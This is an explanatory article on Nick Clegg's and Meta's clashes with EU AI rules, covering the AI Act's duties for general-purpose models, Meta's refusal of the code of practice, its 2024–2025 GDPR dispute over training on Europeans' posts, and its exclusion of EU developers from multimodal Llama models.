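# Nick Clegg and Meta's clashes with EU AI regulation

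## Who is Nick Clegg, and what did he object to in the EU's AI Act?

Sir Nick Clegg is a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom. From 2018 until early 2025 he worked for Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where he became president of global affairs. In that job he argued that the European Union's artificial intelligence rules were unclear and fragmented, and were causing Europe to fall behind in AI. In 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and then kept its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU.

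Clegg spent five years as an official of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and five as a member of the European Parliament, which amends and adopts them together with the member states. According to Thought Economics' *Sir Nick Clegg*, he entered the British parliament in 2005, led the Liberal Democrats from 2007 and was deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. At Meta he was the chief decision-maker on policy and the company's main contact with governments. In December 2025 he announced that he was joining Hiro Capital, a venture capital firm that backs European technology companies, as a general partner, which gives him an investor's interest in how Europe regulates. When a CNN journalist asked him in September 2026 about reports concerning Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, he replied that he did not speak for the company.

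Llama, Meta's family of AI models, was at the centre of the company's quarrel with Europe. Llama models were open-weight, meaning anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Meta called this "open source", a label that many open-source advocates reject because the licence restricts what users may do.

Much commentary on the dispute confuses the GDPR with the AI Act. The GDPR, in force since 2018, governs any use of personal data, from sending newsletters to training language models. National data protection authorities enforce it, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead on Meta because the company's EU headquarters are in Dublin. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, governs AI systems and models. It bans a few practices, sets conditions for high-risk uses and places duties on the makers of large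 models, whom the Commission's AI Office supervises. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR unaffected, with narrow exceptions. A company can therefore comply fully with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. When Meta held back in the summer of 2024, none of the AI Act's duties yet applied.

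### Clegg's objections, 2024 to 2026

Clegg's early criticism was mild, and the EU could have addressed it without amending the AI Act. In June 2024, two months before the Act came into force, he told a conference of the IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, that regulators tended to treat passing a law as a success in itself. He said the proper test was "what is the content of it?" and whether regulators could apply it evenly across the world and in line with what the technology really does (IAPP, 2024). He was also pleased that governments were moving faster on AI than they had on social media. According to Bertuzzi (2024), in *Avoid AI regulatory fragmentation, Meta urges EU and global policymakers*, he worried that the EU would enforce its new rulebook out of step with international arrangements.

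By December 2024 he was harsher. In a public conversation in Dublin with Claire Cronin, the US ambassador to Ireland, he called EU regulation of AI "stuck" and warned of a "museum continent". According to The Irish Times, his main charge against the Act was that lawmakers had created it before generative AI reached the public, and the authorities then had to "retrofit" it. He accused regulators of "fighting yesterday's battles" and of trying to micromanage a technology that was changing as they regulated it.

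Clegg made his bluntest criticism of the Act on 24 September 2026, at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam, more than a year and a half after he had left Meta. He called it "a dog's dinner", British slang for a mess. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) recounts his argument that lawmakers should have paused when generative AI arrived and asked whether they needed a different law. Instead, he said, they added new parts to the old bill, which he compared to "building a plane while it's flying". He said he had warned members of the European Parliament at the time, and that the result could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage. He also criticised the EU for having 27 national data protection authorities, and by his count 17 in Germany alone, all applying a law older than generative AI. That law is the GDPR, so repealing the AI Act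 would not resolve this complaint.

Clegg has never argued for leaving AI unregulated. In Dublin he called regulation necessary, as long as it was balanced with innovation. He dismissed dystopian fears as "largely nonsensical" and said the real worry was AI worsening familiar problems such as disinformation and explicit synthetic images. He went further in Amsterdam, where he said AI labs could no longer expect to go on "marking your own homework" for another decade or two. He also said a public backlash, visible in cancelled American data centre projects, would grow unless everyone had to meet baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability, though he added that this need not mean testing before release.

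Those three words describe quite well what the AI Act requires of the largest models. Clegg seems to object to how lawmakers designed the Act and what it costs companies, much more than to its purpose.

### Did lawmakers retrofit the Act?

Clegg is right about the dates. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT nineteen months later, in November 2022. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning some uses and regulating a longer list of high-risk ones, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A large language model has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly, and during the negotiations lawmakers added separate duties for what they called general-purpose AI models. The version of the text in Algolia's *Article 52a* shows this addition, because the rule for the most powerful models has the kind of number drafters give to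 a provision inserted between two existing ones. That rule is Article 51 in the final law.

It is harder to say whether the retrofit was a mistake. Lawmakers had about eighteen months between ChatGPT's launch and the final text of June 2024, and they gave the models their own chapter instead of forcing them into the categories of 2021. They also expected parts of the law to become outdated. The preamble calls the computing threshold, on which the heaviest duties depend, an initial one that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can amend it without reopening the whole law. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, defended its timing at the same IAPP conference in June 2024. He said it had come just as AI was entering mainstream use, and that it gave industry a sense of direction without hampering innovation. Clegg's alternative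 was to stop and consider a fresh law, but that would have left makers of large models with no AI-specific duties in the EU until the new law was ready.

### What the Act asks of model makers

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The number of duties depends on whether the model is open and whether it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The table draws on Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) and on *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

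| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
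| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Monitor and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The relief for open models is limited. It removes two documentation duties but leaves the two that publishers and artists care about most, on copyright and training data. To qualify, the provider must license the model so that people can access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It was doubtful that Llama met these conditions, so Meta may never have qualified for the relief, whatever the size of the model. inno3's *Open source and AI* cites Llama as an example of "open washing", in which a company publishes a model as open while its licence restricts use in ways that open-source principles do not allow.

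The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

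Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, days before the Act came into force, shows how the threshold works. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. About two of the six go on the model's prediction and about four on working out how to correct it. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

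6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the model would exceed it even allowing for any reasonable error in the rule of thumb. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, comes to about 6.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, so some models in Meta's product family were above it and others were not.

The 405-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold, so it lost any open-source relief and all eight duties in the table applied, though not at once. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into line. Meta can test a model before publishing it as easily as any closed developer can, but some of the other duties suit open-weight models poorly. After publication, Meta cannot watch for incidents, install a fix or withdraw the model, because the copies are on other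 people's computers. Guarding the weights against theft also achieves little once anyone may download them. Open developers therefore have a legitimate complaint, although none of these duties forbids publishing the weights.

Lawmakers knowingly included open models. *Recital 104* of the Act's preamble, in the European Commission's edition, explains that a model's openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse its provider if the model presents a systemic risk. The harms that the Commission names in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. An open licence does not make any of these less likely. On this view, developers should take more care before releasing a model because nobody can recall it once it is published.

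Clegg gave the best reply in his Dublin speech. He said Europe cannot afford the infrastructure to build foundation models, the large general models on which other products rest, and so must depend on "the generosity of strangers", meaning companies that give their models away. If the rules deter those companies, Europeans lose most. But the duties fall on Meta, not on the European firms that build on Llama, and one of those duties would give the firms better information about the model than the open-source relief guarantees. The firms suffer only if Meta decides that compliance is not worth the trouble and withholds the model from Europe.

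### Meta's refusal of the code of practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. Thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice to fill in the detail, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while one that declines must still comply and show this some other way.

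On 18 July 2025, about half a year after Clegg left Meta, his successor, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the EU's AI code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quoted him as writing, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

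The complaint about uncertainty is the odder of the two, because legal certainty was the main thing the code offered. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that did not sign would forgo the legal certainty that signatories get. The Commission maintained that the code, though voluntary, would be the benchmark for compliance, and by 1 August it had confirmed the code as an official way to demonstrate compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

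Most of Meta's rivals signed the code. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies in the first group of signatories, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so a company could object to part of the code without rejecting all of it. Mistral's signature matters for Clegg's argument because Mistral, like Meta, publishes open-weight models and evidently found the code acceptable.

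Meta has not changed its mind about this code. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Meta was not among them. Reports in July 2026 that Meta had signed an EU code of practice concern a different document, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy for Europe, announced that decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, and also warned against a growing array of labels and "additional regulatory complexity". PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) pointed out that a company can refuse the code on models and accept the one on labels without contradicting itself.

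### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU has since amended the Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. It mainly delayed deadlines, moving the duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the technical standards that companies needed to check their compliance did not yet exist.

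Some other changes eased the rules for companies. They must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, and more mid-sized firms qualify for lower fines. But the omnibus also added two bans, on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. It left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, records new powers for the AI Office, including penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues. The Office has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026.

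This is a problem for the retrofit argument. If the trouble with the Act lay in the parts that lawmakers added after ChatGPT, those parts should have been the first to need repair. The EU left them alone and postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which date from the original 2021 design. That doesn't prove the model duties work well, since the AI Office has been able to enforce them for only four months. The omnibus hasn't satisfied critics of the older rules either. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

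In June 2024, Clegg said that passing a law is no measure of success. This milder criticism has held up better than his "dog's dinner" remark. Two years after adopting the Act, the EU had to postpone the law's most demanding requirements within a week of the deadline because it had not finished the standards companies needed in order to comply.

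## Why did Meta stop training AI on Europeans' posts in 2024, and how did the dispute end?

Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts because its lead privacy regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), asked it to in June 2024. The DPC made the request under the GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta began the training on 27 May 2025, almost a year late, with more safeguards and an easier opt-out but the same legal basis. The DPC let the training go ahead without approving it.

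### The pause of June 2024

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it intended to train its large language model on public content that adults in the EU had shared on Facebook and Instagram. It began notifying users on 22 May, and a new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June. On 4 June, Norway's data protection authority wrote that the legality of Meta's approach was "doubtful". Two days later noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the authorities in 11 European countries. noyb (2024) asked them to use an urgency procedure, which lets a national authority order a temporary halt without waiting for the lead regulator.

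Meta gave way on 14 June. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed Meta's decision in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). Fratta (2024), in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, said the company was disappointed by the request, which the DPC had made on behalf of Europe's data protection authorities. Because this was a request and not an order, Meta had nothing to appeal against, and no authority had to explain in a reasoned decision what was wrong with the plan.

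Meta also withheld Meta AI, its assistant, from Europe. Fratta, who worked on privacy policy at the company, argued that without local information it would offer people "a second-rate experience". The DPC had asked Meta to delay training, but Meta itself chose to withhold the assistant. Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* that X had also stopped training on Europeans' data and that LinkedIn had not tried to, yet both kept offering AI in Europe. Meta launched a text-only version of the assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before the training began.

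### Which data, and how people could object

Meta said the plan covered adults' public posts, comments, and photos with their captions. Fratta said Meta would not use private messages between friends and family or anything from the accounts of Europeans under 18, but expected it to use other material later, such as people's exchanges with its AI features.

noyb had read the new privacy policy and found something much larger. On its reading, Meta could take almost everything it had collected since 2007, public or not, including data from dormant accounts and from third parties. Chats between individuals seemed to be the only exception.

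Both accounts may have been accurate, since Fratta described Meta's plans and noyb described everything the policy would allow. But the GDPR requires a company to tell people what it wants their data for, so a policy that permits nearly any use is flawed even if the company's plans are modest. Meta published its narrower account four days after noyb complained.

People who did not want to take part had to submit an objection form. Meta said it had sent more than two billion notifications and emails linking to the form, which people could reach in three clicks. If someone objected before training began, Meta would leave their data out of that round and every later one. noyb called the form "a farce" because users had to log in and give personal reasons, and because some 400 million people would have to object to stop Meta from using their data. Meta had some basis for asking for reasons, since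 the GDPR's right to object refers to a person's particular situation. But Fratta also promised to honour every European objection, so it is hard to see why Meta asked for them.

### The legitimate interest test

The GDPR permits the use of personal data only on one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which would have required Meta to get each user's permission first. Meta relied instead on legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without permission if it passes a three-step test.

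A company relying on legitimate interest must first name a purpose that is lawful, real and specific. Meta said it wanted to build models that understood Europe's languages, geography and culture. Schrems replied that the privacy policy mentioned only "AI technology", which he said was no more limited in law than "using your data in databases" and could cover a chatbot, aggressive advertising or a killer drone. He also cited a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. His complaint about vagueness was a good one in June 2024. The precedent helps him less, because the judges objected to the balance between Meta's interests and those of its users, and did not hold that a commercial aim is illegitimate.

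Next, the company must need the data, meaning no less intrusive method would work equally well. Schrems disputed that need in May 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*, he said that consent from 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users would be "clearly sufficient" for learning EU languages and idioms. He added that other developers had built better models without such data.

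Whether Schrems is right depends on how one defines the purpose of the training. Posts from 40 million people would surely teach a model colloquial German, but a tenth of Maltese or Estonian speakers would supply far less text, and the people who agree may not write like those who don't. If the purpose is to build the best possible model, more data nearly always helps, so the necessity step excludes almost nothing. Schrems's 10% was an estimate that no trial supported, and Fratta's claim that everyone's posts were needed was no better supported.

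The last step is to weigh the company's interest against people's rights. In Meta's favour, the posts were already public and people could object. The volume and age of the data counted against Meta, as did the inclusion of people who had never agreed to anything. Pesch, a German law professor, observes in the critique *AI hot mess* that users could not use the form to exclude what others had posted about them, and that people without an account had no way to object. The data also included children who had lied about their age to open an adult account.

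Under a separate GDPR rule, purpose limitation, Meta had to justify reusing old posts for AI training as well as the training itself. The rule lets a company reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for. Privacy activists argued that people who joined Facebook years ago had signed up for a social network, not for AI training.

Meta also can't easily remove a person's posts from a model once it has trained on them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, each influenced by many posts, so the only sure way to remove one person's contribution is to train again without it. Fratta stressed that a model is not a database of anybody's information. That is true of how it works, but Pesch cites studies in which researchers extracted passages of training text from several models, including Llama. Someone who objects late is protected only from future training, and Meta cannot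 recall copies of the model that others have already downloaded. I think this is the best argument for the DPC's decision to step in before the training started.

### Were the regulators inconsistent?

Clegg responded on 27 June, two weeks after the pause, with *Europe is no longer producing innovative world class companies* (Clegg, 2024). He blamed Europe's "regulatory complexity and the patchwork of laws" for making companies hesitate, and noted that Meta, Google and others had delayed their AI assistants. The article did not mention the DPC's request or users' posts. *Meta executive told Taoiseach Europe should have ‘open approach’ to AI development* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that he emailed it the same day to Simon Harris, then prime minister of Ireland. Clegg argued for the training itself in an Italian newspaper interview, saying that as a European he did not want his children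 using AI "trained on data from California or Iowa". *Meta’s Clegg tries to shame EU into dismantling consumer protections* (Walsh, 2024) quoted the interview with scorn.

That September, Meta coordinated a broader appeal, the open letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*. The heads of SAP, Spotify, Ericsson and thyssenkrupp were among those who signed it. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed for Meta, but Clegg did not. The signatories complained that data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about which data companies could use for training, and asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions". The letter did not mention the AI Act.

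Besides consistent rules, the signatories asked for decisions that would "enable European data to be used in AI training". A uniform ban across Europe would have been consistent, but it would have left Meta no happier. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* quoted an analyst, Scott Wallsten, who found the letter vague and noticed that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed.

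Still, Schrems acknowledged that the complaint had substance. He told Meyer that the companies were "absolutely right that there are conflicting views" among the authorities, and that some official guidance showed no understanding of how language models work. Norway's authority doubted the plan's legality, while Hamburg's argued in a July 2024 paper that language models do not themselves contain personal data. Another analyst in GZERO Media's article mentioned differences between the Dutch and French authorities over web scraping, though that concerns data from other people's websites, not a platform's use of its own users' posts.

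Britain kept a nearly identical copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also asked Meta to pause. Meta simplified its objection form, gave people longer to use it, and announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead with the training there. In a post on X, reproduced in Nation.Cymru's *Meta to begin training AI on public posts*, Clegg called this "good news for innovation" and said the EU plans remained on hold while regulators there were "unable to agree how the law should be applied".

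This supports Clegg's complaint about fragmented enforcement better than it supports any complaint about the law. Under much the same law, a single British regulator, the ICO, let Meta proceed about eight months sooner than the EU's authorities did. But the ICO had not settled the legal question, so Meta went ahead at its own legal risk. Meta described the ICO's position as clarity and certainty, whereas ICO (2024) stated that it had "not provided regulatory approval" and that Meta had to show it was complying with the law.

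### The EDPB opinion and the restart

In September 2024 the DPC used the GDPR's procedure for such disagreements and asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a formal opinion on AI models. The Board, in which the national authorities agree common positions, issued its opinion on 17 December.

The Board concluded that consent is not always necessary for training, because a developer can rely on legitimate interest if it passes all three steps of the test. A trained model counts as anonymous only if the developer shows that people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it. The Board also warned that unlawful training can make the later use of a model unlawful. It did not rule on Meta's plan, and left each authority to apply the criteria case by case. Meyer (2024), in *Europe’s privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do*, thought the guidance might be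 clear enough for Meta to launch new services in Europe.

Meta sent the DPC revised documents in February 2025 and announced in April that training would start on 27 May. In the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, the regulator listed what Meta had changed since the previous summer:

- It had notified users again, given them more notice, and explained how to switch old posts from public to private.
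- The objection form was easier to use, worked inside the apps and in every European country, and had been open for over a year.
- Meta had improved its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering what the model produces.
- It had updated its risk assessments, including one on whether training was compatible with the purpose for which it had first collected the posts.

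These were improvements, particularly for anyone who wanted to object. But Meta still relied on an opt-out instead of asking people first, which was noyb's main concern.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also told Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, Meta's report was due only after the company had completed a training run with European data. The regulator will therefore learn whether the safeguards worked only after the posts are already in the model. The DPC also wrote that it had "not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. It used the same words about LinkedIn, which had narrowed its training plans after similar talks, and it had opened a formal inquiry into X, so it is hard to argue that the DPC singled Meta out.

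### The court cases

noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May 2025, threatening an injunction or a class action. Meta answered that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", as Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025) reported. A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, got to court first. It asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, and the judges refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

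They applied the three steps much as Meta had hoped. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, they accepted the development of an AI product as a legitimate interest. On necessity, they found it credible that Meta had examined alternatives, such as synthetic data generated by software, and found them less suitable. In weighing the interests, they gave weight to the removal of names and telephone numbers, the right to object, and the posts already being public. They also held that users could expect Meta to train on what they posted from 26 June 2024. For older posts, which cover most of Facebook's history, Meta had to rely on the other safeguards.

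The association had also cited the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. The judges replied that Meta was only putting Facebook and Instagram data into a common pool, without linking the same person's data from the two services.

Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing, but Pesch raised a serious objection about sensitive data. The GDPR gives special protection to information on subjects such as health, religion and political opinion, and it does not accept legitimate interest as a ground for using it. Facebook posts contain a lot of this information. The judges reasoned that the purpose of the stricter rule did not require them to apply it here, though that is a major question to decide in a summary case.

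Pesch also criticised the judges for relying on the DPC's statement, which had appeared the night before the hearing and contained no legal reasoning. The DPC had not approved the training. Two people at the hearing, one of them from the plaintiff's side, told Pesch that the judges had seemed inclined to rule against Meta. They also said that Hamburg's authority had dropped its view that models contain no personal data and had promised its own urgency procedure. After the judgment, the authority deferred to the court and abandoned that plan for the sake of a consistent European position.

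Mondaq notes that the ruling rested on only a summary assessment and could not be appealed, and that full proceedings could end differently. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, brought another challenge in Schleswig-Holstein in June 2025, a month after training had begun. The court dismissed its application on 12 August without deciding whether the training was lawful, because SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long.

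### noyb's complaints and the Digital Omnibus

noyb's complaints of June 2024 went slowly. Austria's authority refused the urgency procedure that August, as noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* records, partly because Meta had already paused, and passed the case to the DPC. noyb lists one of the complaints as "Lost" after a DPC decision of 16 March 2026. It gives no grounds for the decision and records no appeal. The complaint concerned the plan of 2024, which Meta revised before carrying it out, so the defeat does not establish that the training of 2025 was lawful.

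The European Commission has proposed writing part of Meta's position into the GDPR. The data half of its Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, would add an article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Companies would still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test, and people would gain an unconditional right to object. A second change would allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to keep it out and removed what it found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. Neither change was part of the AI Act amendments of July 2026.

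The new article would add little to what the EDPB said in December 2024, apart from a stronger right to object. The change on sensitive data matters more because it addresses the weakest part of the Cologne judgment. Neither would resolve Schrems's question about whether Meta needs everyone's posts or only those of people who agree.

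## Why did Meta keep its multimodal Llama models out of the EU?

Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, referring to the GDPR and its own stalled plan to train on Europeans' posts. Fear of the privacy regulators probably explains why Meta held the models back in July 2024. It doesn't explain why Meta denied the models to European developers but let American companies build products on them and sell those products in Europe.

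### The announcement of July 2024

On 17 July 2024, a month after Meta paused the training, Axios reported that the company would withhold its next multimodal model, and later ones, from customers in the EU. Meta cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It planned to use the models in smartphones and its Ray-Ban smart glasses, and to offer them to outside developers under an open licence. Meta still planned to release a larger, text-only Llama 3 model in Europe, and did so six days later as Llama 3.1 405B.

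Some journalists connected the decision with the AI Act. Qian, writing for BTW Media, mentioned it alongside the Act's August 2026 deadline. In *Meta*, the German technology site heise online could not tell whether the cause was the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. But Axios attributed the decision to the problem of how to train on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not to the AI Act.

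Meta's choice of models supports Axios's account. The AI Act doesn't prohibit multimodal models, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU even though the computing used to train it was far above the threshold for the Act's heaviest duties. The largest multimodal model Meta withheld that autumn had 90 billion parameters and was built on a 70-billion-parameter text model that fell below the threshold. If Meta had been worried about the AI Act, it would have held back the 405-billion-parameter model first.

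### How the licence shut out European developers

Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024 with two small text-only models and two larger ones that could also read images. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a "worldwide" right to use, copy, modify and distribute them. However, the licence incorporates by reference a separate *Use Policy*, which withholds these rights for any multimodal model from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The policy exempts end users of products that contain the models.

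Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, released with the models in April 2025, has the same wording but a much wider effect, because every Llama 4 model that Meta released was multimodal. European developers no longer had a text-only alternative in the newest generation. Meta had even put the clause in its policy for Llama 3.3, although it didn't apply to that model. When a developer asked about it in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, a thread by ptrdvn on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Meta's account replied that the model was text only. Hugging Face also enforced the restriction on Llama 3.2. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes a notice on the model pages saying that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

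Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* settles most practical questions about who may use the models:

| Who | May they use multimodal Llama? |
|---|---|
| A start-up based in Berlin | No, only the text-only models |
| The start-up's American subsidiary | Yes, if the Berlin company takes no part in development or distribution |
| A US firm selling its product in France | Yes, and engineers in its EU offices may work on the product |
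| An EU resident employed by a US firm | Yes for the job, no for personal projects |
| A person in France using an app built on the model | Yes |

Meta also invites researchers, universities and public bodies whose use the licence forbids to write in, and considers their requests case by case.

The final terms were looser for American firms than many had expected. They allowed companies outside the EU to offer products based on the models in Europe, which Axios had suggested in July might not be possible. An American company could sell French shops an assistant that reads product photos, while a French competitor could not build one on the same model. The restrictions therefore did much more harm to European developers than to European consumers, who lost fairly little.

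The clause also covers fewer countries than the GDPR. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply the GDPR as members of the European Economic Area (EEA), but their companies kept their rights to the models because they are outside the EU. A firm in Oslo could use the models even though Norway's data protection authority had called the legality of Meta's training plan "doubtful". Meta knew the difference between the two areas, because the same licence uses the EEA and Switzerland to determine which Meta company is party to the contract. If Meta had needed the clause because of the GDPR, the EEA would have been the natural boundary.

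### Was Llama still "open source"?

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition of open source that most software developers use. That definition requires that a licence not discriminate against any person or group. A licence that excludes a continent's developers fails that test, whatever its other terms. In the thread *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* on the organisation's forum, a contributor wrote, "Llama 4 is still not Open Source and Europeans are excluded."

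Critics already had other objections to Meta calling Llama open source. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's separate permission, and the use policy rules out some fields, such as the operation of critical infrastructure. Few companies have that many users, but the EU clause affected ordinary start-ups and hobbyists. Meta could fairly reply that free weights are useful whatever anyone calls them. It is more careful in its FAQ than in its marketing. Asked there whether Llama models are open source, Meta answers that they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

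The clause also seems to disqualify Meta's multimodal Llama models from the AI Act's exemptions for open models, because those exemptions depend on rights that Meta withholds from companies in the EU. The 700-million-user rule was probably enough to disqualify them anyway, since the Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences have restrictions based on the number of users.

The clause also does not seem to take Meta outside the Act. Under the same guidelines, a developer whose model ends up in a product on the EU market is responsible for the model unless the developer has clearly excluded that market, but Meta allows American firms to sell such products there.

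### Does Meta's reason hold up?

Meta argues that models must be trained on Europeans' posts to serve Europeans well. That is plausible for a consumer assistant, which will disappoint people if it gets their slang wrong or can't tell them much about their town.

But this is a poor reason for the ban. The text-only Llama models lacked the same posts, and a text model requires a grasp of idiom at least as much as one that also processes images. People in France could still use American apps built on the multimodal model, so the ban did not protect them from any gaps in its knowledge of France. And a Berlin start-up could have tested the model and trained it further on its own German material, without Meta deciding in advance that the result would be too poor for Germans.

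The argument is even harder to accept given Meta's plans for Britain. Meta said in July 2024 that it would release the multimodal model there, although British data protection law was nearly identical to the GDPR. Meta had also paused its training on British posts at that point, so it was no better able to teach a model about Britain than about the EU. A Meta representative gave Axios a different reason: EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. This complaint about delay fits Meta's behaviour better than the one about data quality.

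X and LinkedIn offered AI in Europe without training on Europeans' data. According to Meyer, Meta held that deploying its models there was not worthwhile if they could not learn about Europe. Meta was entitled to make that commercial judgement, but the GDPR did not require it to keep the models out.

Meta could have given a better explanation for treating images differently from text, but its statement did not include it, and ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that the company had not specified its concerns. Photographs on Facebook show identifiable people, many of whom never opened an account, and removing every face from a collection of pictures is harder than removing a telephone number from a post. A cautious lawyer might well approve the text model and stop the multimodal one for that reason.

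### What rivals released in the EU

Other developers were releasing multimodal models in the EU during the same months. Anthropic launched Claude, which could already read images, there in May 2024. OpenAI offered GPT-4o to Europeans that month, though it didn't release its advanced voice feature in the EU until October. Both were closed models, which their makers could alter or withdraw at any time.

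Two open-weight releases are a closer comparison. Alibaba published versions of its Qwen2-VL model at the end of August 2024, and the French company Mistral released Pixtral 12B in September, two weeks before Llama 3.2. Both companies used Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that doesn't exclude Europe. The GDPR therefore didn't stop them from letting Europeans download multimodal models, and the Berlin start-up had alternatives.

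Meta faced a more immediate legal problem than Mistral, which had no social network and which no regulator had asked to stop using its users' posts. Meta told Axios that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* agreed, but added that neither users nor regulators had explicitly approved the practice. Google also faced risk. The DPC opened an inquiry in September 2024 into how Google had developed one of its language models, but Google kept its multimodal Gemini models available in Europe.

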